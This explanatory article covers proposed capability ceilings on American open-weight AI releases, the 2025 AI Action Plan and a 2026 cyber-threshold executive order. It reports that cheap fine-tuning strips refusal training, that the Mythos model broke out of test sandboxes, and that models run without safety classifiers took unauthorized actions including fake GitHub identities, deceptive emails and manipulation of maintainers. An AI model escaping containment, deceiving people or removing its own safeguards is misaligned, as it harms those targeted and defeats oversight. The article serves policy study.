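# Proposed capability ceilings on American open-weight AI releases

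## Open-weight models and what a ceiling on their release would mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and everyone else reaches the model through a website, app or programming interface. A capability ceiling on open-weight releases would bar developers, permanently or temporarily, from publishing the weights of any model whose dangerous capabilities, such as making pathogens or attacking computer networks, exceed a set level.

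As of early December 2026, the United States has no binding federal ceiling on open-weight releases, and federal policy favors them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open release, and the voluntary federal review of frontier models set up under Executive Order 14409 reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. In the latest step, reported on December 6, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies and researchers have proposed several kinds of ceiling, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and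 Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them. On December 2, a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A language model turns a text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To train the model, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text through it and adjust the weights slightly each time its predictions miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored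 in a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a fully open-source release would include the training data and code. Most developers who publish weights withhold these. Closed models also vary in openness, from those no outsider can access to those customers can retrain through the company's interface. For a ceiling, the important step is from hosted access to a downloadable file.

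Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model to write medical notes, and a language community might use it to add a language the developer ignored. Fine-tuning has become cheap, largely because of a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. A block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights holds about 67 million numbers. A LoRA correction made from two 8,192-by-8 blocks holds about 131,000, or 0.2 percent as many.

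Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harm. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, limits on accounts, and staff who look for patterns of abuse. A company that hosts its model can apply both kinds. If it publishes the weights, the trained refusals come with them, but the company can only recommend the outside safeguards to users.

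### What changes when the weights are public

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it somewhere else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch it for every user at once or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can only issue a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

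A developer that releases a model's weights also loses sight of how people use it. A hosted service has accounts and logs, so staff can notice a customer who repeatedly asks for attack code and block them. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer has no such records. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes partial substitutes, such as watching publicly posted variants of a model or inferring likely misuse from abuse of comparable hosted systems, but acknowledges that they do not fully make up for the loss. That admission is somewhat more credible because the framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI, a company that itself publishes weights.

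A downloader can also remove the model's safeguards. Deleting a filter that runs beside the model takes almost no skill. Undoing refusal training takes a little more, but published experiments have found it very inexpensive. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes several, including one in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Newer defenses have not held up much better. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques designed to resist this kind of tampering. Tse and colleagues report that the safety-trained model will generate the examples on request, so the attacker may not have to write them.

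Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through its maker's own fine-tuning service, but the company can shut that service down. Retraining the largest open models takes expensive hardware and expertise, which keeps most people from doing it themselves, but one capable team can remove a model's refusals and post the result for everybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of such variants. The most durable defense so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Even then, a user can supply the missing information in documents for the model to read.

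Companies on opposite sides of the policy dispute largely agree that developers lose control of open weights after release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open weights and that nobody can withdraw them once released. The same month Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights that Microsoft, Meta and others signed. The letter says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei doubts that defenders always gain more than attackers, especially in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a pathogen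 might.

### The five parts of a ceiling

To work as a rule, a statement such as "no one may publish a dangerously capable model" needs a trigger, a capability line, a test, a body that decides and a consequence. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show what each one does. Millrace, a company in Ohio, has trained a model called Heron and wants to publish the weights.

Testing for dangerous capability is slow and expensive, and most models are harmless, so the rule first needs a trigger, an easily checked property that decides which models must be tested. Suppose the trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the law sets it at 10^26. Heron took three times that, so Millrace must have it tested. A university lab whose model took a thousandth as much as Heron can publish without testing. Exceeding the trigger does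 not mean Heron is dangerous, and a badly chosen trigger misses real harms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, made this point in its 2024 review of open weights. According to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, people generate child sexual abuse imagery with models well below the 10 billion parameters then used to define a "dual-use foundation model".

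The capability line defines what a model must not be able to do if its developer is to publish the weights. For cyberattacks, it might be breaking into a well-defended network without human help. For autonomy, it might be keeping itself running and paying its own bills. For biology, lawmakers would probably define the line in terms of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Suppose novices with a search engine complete five of the twenty steps in a harmless stand-in for growing a virus, and the law sets the line at ten. The developer may not publish the weights if novices complete ten or more steps with the model's help.

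The test result depends heavily on which version of Heron the testers use. The version Millrace plans to ship refuses most of the questions, and novices using it complete six steps. When the testers fine-tune the refusals away, as any competent downloader could, novices complete twelve. Tse and colleagues argue that the second figure is the relevant one for open weights, because an assessment has to reflect the most that a well-resourced user could get from the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view. Developers can run this kind of test. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that the results stayed below its high-capability thresholds.

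Millrace could read the figure of twelve and make the decision itself, but it has spent a great deal of money on Heron and wants customers. The alternatives include a private auditor and a government office such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Whoever decides needs the authority to give an order, because a testing office that can only advise leaves the decision with the company.

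The last part of a ceiling is what happens when a model exceeds it. The NTIA listed several options: an outright prohibition, licenses for those who may receive the weights, a staged release to gradually wider groups, or official approval of the license terms before publication. Tse and colleagues would suspend release for a model in their "red zone" and allow staged or restricted access in the "yellow" one. They cite GLM-5.3, which was available first to vetted security partners and then to users of a hosted service, with the weights released to the public only after the safety evaluations. Millrace could probably sell hosted access to Heron, with filters and monitoring, but would have to keep the weights on its servers. Any consequence has to take effect before publication, because a fine imposed afterwards might deter the next company but would not recover the copies of Heron already downloaded.

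A release gate is the full procedure, from trigger to consequence, and the ceiling is the level at which it blocks release. A gate can also apply to closed models, and Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Under such a scheme, the ceiling could still be lower for open-weight models, as Tse and colleagues recommend, because a hosted model has working safeguards that reduce some of the risk.

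### Three measures that are not ceilings

A ban on all open weights would stop Millrace from publishing even a small translation model, which a ceiling would still allow. Much of the public argument in 2026 has blurred this difference. The signers of the Nvidia letter argued against prohibiting open weights, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company not to have joined them. Yet Amodei also rejected a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The letter also warns against "premature restrictions", which could include a ceiling, depending on what its signers consider premature.

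A ban on Chinese models would not apply to Millrace, because it depends on where a model comes from. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office shows the concerns behind such proposals, which are that Chinese weights may contain hidden backdoors and that defense contractors use coding tools built on them. Axios also reported that the administration had considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Those may be good reasons to keep a model out of a weapons program, but they apply equally to weak and strong models, and a ban based on origin would still allow a dangerous American release.

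The third measure is a duty to publish safety documents. The leading American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the state's implementation choices as important well beyond California. Under such a duty, Millrace could truthfully disclose that novices using a stripped Heron complete twelve of twenty steps, and then publish the weights. Disclosure gives regulators evidence they would otherwise lack and may shame a company into withholding a model, but it does not set a capability level at which release is prohibited.

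### Absolute lines and marginal risk

The ten-step line in the Millrace case is absolute, meaning it stays the same whatever other developers have published. Many people in the debate prefer to ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Suppose another company's open model already brings novices to eleven steps, and Heron brings them to twelve. The absolute line blocks Heron, though blocking it keeps very little from anyone. A relative line that allowed up to two steps more than the best public model would let Heron through.

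A relative line has the weakness of rising as new models are released. After Heron the baseline is twelve steps, and if six more releases each added one step, novices would reach eighteen without any developer breaking the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation, and Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed where the threshold should be. A relative American line would also depend on foreign releases, since most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

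How strict a relative ceiling is depends on its baseline. Tse and colleagues compare an open release with closed models as well as existing tools, and reserve the heaviest scrutiny for releases that exceed the closed frontier. This comparison favors open release, because the public can use closed models only with filters and monitoring by their owners. Open developers also reach this baseline quickly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with any baseline. A regulator that adopted a relative ceiling today would therefore often lack the measurements to apply it.

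Even an absolute threshold can change over time. A capability does less damage once software makers have patched the flaws it exploits, or once DNA suppliers screen their orders, so Tse and colleagues treat a society's defenses at the time of release as part of the threshold. On that view, Millrace might publish Heron unchanged two years later if the defenses had caught up.

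## Why the 2025 AI Action Plan has no release gate

A year before the AI Action Plan, the Biden administration considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. President Biden had directed the Commerce Department to study the question in Executive Order 14110. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, took 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July. NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make that evidence harder to collect, because researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study.

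The July 2025 AI Action Plan kept the idea of government testing but dropped thresholds. It explains why the administration wanted American open models, but not why the administration set no limit for the most dangerous ones. The best evidence of the reason is what officials said before and after the plan's release.

### What NTIA proposed in 2024

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA asked the government to collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the evidence crossed them. This could include restricting weights, but only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights. These proposals would have supplied two of the five parts of a release gate, a trigger and a test.

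Officials would keep a file on each risk, including unlikely ones, with at least one indicator, a threshold for it and a list of possible responses. Some of the indicators NTIA suggested were technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings. Others were social, such as how widely people had adopted a system, or how easily someone could get the physical materials for an attack. NTIA put particular weight on leading indicators, which are signs of what open models will be able to do later. One is what closed models can already do, because they usually gain a capability before open models. NTIA called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway", since a restriction works best before anyone has published a model with the capability.

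NTIA set no numerical thresholds and was wary of relying on model size. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model was big enough to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The report's appendix does work through an example of how officials might decide, with a warning that it illustrates a process and does not recommend actual thresholds. In the example, AI models make it easier for a domestic attacker to build a weapon. Officials ask how much training a person would need to build it with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. The answers lead to a cell in a grid of possible responses:

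| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
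| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to certain materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the services customers use to retrain closed models. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells. It is the only option in two of them, where a model would let an average adult or a hobbyist build the weapon even though the law tightly controls the materials. It is never an option where the builder would still need a doctorate. Although NTIA disclaimed the details, this amounts to a capability line based on who the model enables.

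The monitoring does not seem to have become a program. NTIA had admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Six months later President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had required some developers to give the government their safety test results. NTIA had counted those results as part of the evidence base. No agency appears to have published a set of risk files with thresholds, though government testing continued at the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. The Action Plan gave NTIA the different task of bringing companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

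### Testing without a consequence

Three officials signed the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, signing as national security adviser. Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, drafted most of it.

Open models have their own section in the plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces. According to that section, whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's job is to create a supportive environment. Five recommendations follow. The government should:

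- help create spot and forward markets for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through a pilot program called the National AI Research Resource;
- prepare that pilot to become a lasting operation;
- publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research;
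- have NTIA promote adoption among smaller businesses.

None of the five deals with misuse, removed safeguards or testing before release.

The AI Action Plan addresses testing for dangerous capabilities much later, in its section on international diplomacy and security. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It asks CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI would also examine Chinese and other adversaries' models for backdoors, and federal agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to keep the evaluations current. The section does not distinguish between open and closed models or say that CAISI should finish its tests before a developer publishes a model.

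The plan therefore provides for a test and a body to run it, but includes no requirement to test, no capability threshold and no consequence for a bad result. In the invented case of Heron, Millrace could have declined CAISI's test, or taken it and published the weights whatever the result. The closest the plan comes to a consequence is a suggestion, in a section on building better evaluations, that regulators explore over time how to use evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That could matter for a medical product, but existing law sets no capability ceiling on open-weight releases.

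The plan is stricter about biology, but its strict requirements concern DNA. Building a virus from its genetic sequence generally requires buying or printing the DNA, and many laboratories order it from specialist suppliers. Under the plan, any institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen the sequences in each order and verify the customer's identity. The plan calls for enforcement mechanisms instead of voluntary attestation, and for suppliers to share data about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious.

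So the administration was willing to use compulsion to prevent a biological attack, and applied it at the point where someone needs physical material. NTIA had recommended considering this kind of downstream measure before restricting weights. In NTIA's example grid, moving a material from an unrestricted supplier to a heavily regulated one changes the response from "models or materials" to "do nothing" for a builder with a master's degree. Regulating the material does not solve the problem for a builder with less training. If a model could guide an average adult past heavy regulation, the only response left in the grid is to restrict models, and the Action Plan has no provision for doing that.

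### Reasons in the plan's text

The 2025 AI Action Plan gives several reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments, and *The White House's plan for open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes this as the reason with the greatest long-term impact. The Action Plan also says that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". It aims for those standards to come from American models "founded on American values".

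These are good reasons to want many open models, but most of them are compatible with a ceiling that stops only a few releases. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records in-house with a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The geostrategic reason is harder to reconcile with a ceiling, because foreign users might turn to Chinese models if the strongest American ones were unavailable. The drafters did not discuss a ceiling, so they did not have to say how they would weigh the loss of those users against the danger of releasing the strongest models.

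The 2025 AI Action Plan opens with a section on removing "red tape", which describes Executive Order 14110 as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime" and argues that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage". A mandatory release gate would be the kind of procedure this section opposes, although the words "at this early stage" leave room for one later.

The red-tape section would also keep federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but it promises not to interfere with "prudent" ones. A state that adopted its own capability ceiling could therefore expect a dispute over whether the ceiling was burdensome or prudent. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) doubted that the funding threat would have much effect. He found it hard to identify any significant AI-related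 federal money that states stood to lose.

### What officials said elsewhere

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest early signal on February 11, 2025, when he told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The technology newsletter Platformer quoted the line the following month in *America crafts an AI action plan*. The plan's introduction cites the speech in a footnote, as the copy that Chiang posted shows. In April, in his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him, Kratsios accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear", according to Mathews (2025) in *Trump's tech and science policy chief says Biden led with 'spirit of fear'*. When the plan came out, Sacks said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, as Crowdfund Insider reported in *White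 House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

All three men were plainly unsympathetic to precautionary rules. But none of these remarks is specifically about open weights, and an official who wants to win a race could still object to giving the other side the strongest models.

Ball's account of how the plan came together suggests a more practical explanation. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving the White House, he said that OSTP has no formal power and controls no budget. He called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls". It recommends more than 90 actions, which he wanted agencies to be able to take with their existing legal authority and money. A binding release gate would not easily have met that condition, because it would probably have required an act of Congress or a disputed reading of an older law.

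The plan's format cannot fully explain the missing release gate, because the plan also calls for new export controls on components of chipmaking equipment and enforceable rules on DNA orders. It could have recommended that the Commerce Department study a rule for model weights, or that CAISI propose a capability threshold. Either step would have used existing powers.

Ball's own views are consistent with the plan. In a September 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Wiblin, asked how he reconciled his worries about AI with his opposition to most regulation. Ball answered that his big concern was locking society into "some suboptimal dynamic" that would bring about the outcome everyone wanted to avoid. Wiblin summarized him as favoring "robust" measures, ones that people are unlikely to regret however the technology develops. By this reasoning, building up a testing office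 is safer than writing a threshold into law. Ball was speaking for himself by then, and he has since joined OpenAI to work on its frontier AI policy, according to *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

The most direct official explanation came a year after the plan, when Kratsios spoke at Startup School 2026, run by the startup investor Y Combinator. There was a dispute at the time over rumors that the White House was about to restrict open weights. *What Is the White House's AI Action Plan?*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, summarizes his remarks. He said that the administration's support for open models had not changed, and that it deliberately avoids fixed thresholds, such as a set amount of training compute, because they go out of date quickly and governments find them hard to revise. His examples were the compute threshold in Biden's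 executive order and the European Union's AI Act, which he said was finished before ChatGPT existed.

The dates in the second example are wrong. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT, but legislators adopted it in 2024 after adding rules for general-purpose models. The broader point about compute is reasonable, and NTIA had made a similar one. It applies less well to a threshold based on what a model can do, which doesn't have to change each time developers find more efficient ways to train models. NTIA proposed using several indicators and continually revising them, whereas Kratsios wanted to avoid fixed thresholds altogether.

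Kratsios's view of the risks may explain more about the lack of a release gate than his argument about thresholds does. According to MindStudio, he called the biological risk from AI "a bit overblown", because people had been warning about it since 2021 or 2022 and nothing had happened. He considered cyber risk a current concern and still wanted the government to be able to test models. An official who thinks this way has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a biological ceiling. But he was speaking in 2026, and his view in July 2025 may have been different.

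### What the circumstances suggest

Three further explanations fit the plan but are inferences from the circumstances of mid-2025. None of the officials quoted above gave them as reasons for leaving out a gate.

One explanation is that no open model was yet capable enough for a ceiling to stop. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, which was worried about the danger. Its March 2025 comments to OSTP discussed R1, the open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had not shown capabilities directly relevant to national security, but that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the tester's malicious purpose was clear. A reader could fairly conclude that the safeguards on open models were poor, but that the models were not yet capable enough for this to matter much.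 OpenAI's adversarial tests of its gpt-oss models, published the month after the plan, were consistent with that reading. However, the AI Action Plan predicted serious risks "in the near future", which is a reason to prepare a gate even if no current model would fail it.

Competition with China probably mattered more. In late 2024, some Republicans wanted to restrict open models because of it. Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively barred American developers from releasing open weights, as Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described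 the plan's support for open models as unexpected for this reason.

DeepSeek released R1 between those two events. Once a Chinese company was giving away a model close to the best American ones, withholding American weights no longer kept much from China, and it risked leaving the world's developers to build on Chinese models. Meta made this argument in its comments on the plan, writing that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and allow companies like DeepSeek to set the standard.

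The remaining possible explanation is the balance of opinion in the more than 10,000 comments that OSTP received, including Meta's. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that support for open models was common among the companies and research groups that responded. Just Security compared about a dozen of the more prominent submissions by theme. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote that restricting open models now "would not improve public safety or further national security". Two security think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted the United States to stay at the frontier of open models. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, urged the government to keep resisting undue restrictions on weights.

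The respondents who worried most about dangerous capabilities asked mainly for tests. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess new foreign and domestic models quickly, and to keep the AI Safety Institute and establish it in statute. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted an official definition of frontier AI so that security rules would apply to the riskiest models. That definition comes closest to a release trigger, but Just Security's thematic summary describes no proposal to bar the release of weights above a set capability. OpenAI (2025) wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". It called the choice between open and closed models a false one, and wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended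 both American leadership in open models and more government capacity to evaluate models for national security. What the plan eventually did on both subjects closely matches the table of contents of IFP's submission.

Commercial interest shaped some of these comments. Meta (2024) had told NTIA that any approach to releasing AI involves a tradeoff between risk and reward, and that it was "not dogmatic" about open release. A year later, Platformer found the word "safety" once each in the OpenAI and Google submissions and not at all in Meta's. By then, the companies had heard Vance's speech and could guess what the administration wanted in the comments.

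The comments' influence on the plan is uncertain. Ball told Statecraft that many of them were very helpful, but the example he gave was about electricity for data centers. He also said that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House, and that by late April the draft was already about three-quarters similar to the final version. The comments may have reassured the drafters more than they persuaded them, and they gave the drafters little reason to expect an outcry if they left out a gate.

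### Whether testing keeps later action possible

Critics of the administration's approach thought it left the public exposed. In March 2025, before the plan existed, Platformer summed up the policy as "let's see what happens." By its account, companies could build models that might someday help an ordinary user make a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, and offer them to anyone. When the plan appeared, FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that critics of open models were concerned about misuse and security. The plan supports their criticism insofar as its section on open models lists only benefits. That section does not mention that developers lose control of a model after release, which is the basis of Özcan and colleagues' case for treating advanced open models with more care.

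People who worry about catastrophic risk nevertheless received the plan fairly well. Ball had expected commentators to call it reckless and was surprised when most did not. Bullock listed the section on national security evaluations first among his highlights, and argued that both parties should want the government to have the staff, expertise and legal authority to guard against such risks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed CAISI's role and urged the administration to keep investing in it. The case for investing in CAISI is that nobody can enforce a capability line without reliable tests and people who know how to run them, and in 2025 the government had few of either. After a year of testing frontier models, CAISI would be much better placed to advise Congress on where a line should go.

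This is a good defense of the plan as a first step, but it depends on officials having enough time to respond. Testing the best closed models can warn them about what open models will do next, and they then have NTIA's runway in which to act, which is four to seven months for cyber capabilities by the British estimate. The Action Plan, which was not binding, was published six months after the order that commissioned it. A government that waited for a worrying test result before designing a gate would probably finish after the first open model with the same capability was online. Largely for this reason, NTIA had proposed choosing thresholds and possible responses in advance, which is the part of its proposal the plan left out.

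## The federal cyber threshold of 2026 and the exclusion of open models

In April 2026, less than nine months after the AI Action Plan, Anthropic revealed a closed model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed the White House. President Trump responded in June with an executive order that established a threshold for dangerous cyber capability. The threshold is classified, and developers take part in the review voluntarily. In August, officials limited the review to closed models.

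### Mythos and the change in White House policy

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, on April 7. According to Particle News' *white house weighs controlled mythos access as openai launches vetted cyber model*, British testing showed it could carry out multistep exploit chains, in which an attacker uses one flaw to get into a system and others to gain more control. Anthropic's testers recorded it breaking out of sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain a model during tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell led a meeting about it, and Singapore and South Korea issued advisories.

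Some researchers doubted that Mythos was unique, because small, cheap models had reproduced some of the bugs Anthropic showcased. This suggested that people without access to Mythos could already get part of its capability. It did not show that the small models could have done the same work, because reproducing a bug that someone has already announced is easier than finding it.

The White House soon asked Anthropic not to give more customers access. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, this was apparently because officials feared that the model's cyber skills would get into the wrong hands and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Anthropic could comply by not opening more accounts, but it could not have limited access this way if it had published the weights.

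Before Mythos appeared, officials had started work on a security framework for AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By early May they were also discussing an executive order on new models in general. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The June order took this approach.

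The government still intervened case by case while officials worked out the details. An export directive of June 12 stopped Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they could not give details of how the White House made its choices.

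### What a cyber threshold measures

Two published scores make it hard to tell what officials were reacting to. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported on June 23 that Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and that an updated OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6 percent. OpenAI released its model without any visible objection from the government while Anthropic was fighting the export controls. Officials were either relying on some other measure or acting on something besides capability.

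CyberGym covers only part of what an attacker does. A fuller test would also measure whether a model can find unreported flaws, turn them into working attacks, combine several attacks against one target, and move through a network without setting off alarms. Many break-ins begin when the attacker tricks someone, and a test made up entirely of software flaws would not measure that skill.

While running cyber evaluations in July, Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally saw how Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could behave without key safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The institute had turned these off and given the models internet access. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by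 Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate maintainers of real software. The institute cautioned that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents. Still, the test conditions were roughly those of a downloaded open model, which has no outside filters.

A cyber result also depends on how much computing the testers spend. Suppose they let Heron, the invented model, attack ten isolated copies of a company's network without human help. It gains control of one network with $1,000 of computing per attempt, and six with $50,000. If the threshold is five networks, Heron is well below it on the smaller budget and above it on the larger one. A company that hosts its model can limit how much computing each customer uses, but people who download the weights choose their own budget, so a test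 for open release would need to use the larger one.

Even a clear threshold does not have to block a release. Axios reported that OpenAI released Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach the top threshold on OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk. Most of the skills on such a scale also help defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. The June order was mainly about this defensive use.

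### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's third section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a test and a procedure for developers.

The test is a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement. The order does not describe the threshold or give a number for it. The test does not consider biology or autonomy, so the ability to guide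 someone through making a pathogen would not make a model "covered".

This arrangement put the security agencies in charge. The Action Plan had relied on CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the order, the department has only a consulting role, through the institute's director.

The procedure begins when a developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", so it precedes even a limited release. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Another section of the order tells Homeland Security to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get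 cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

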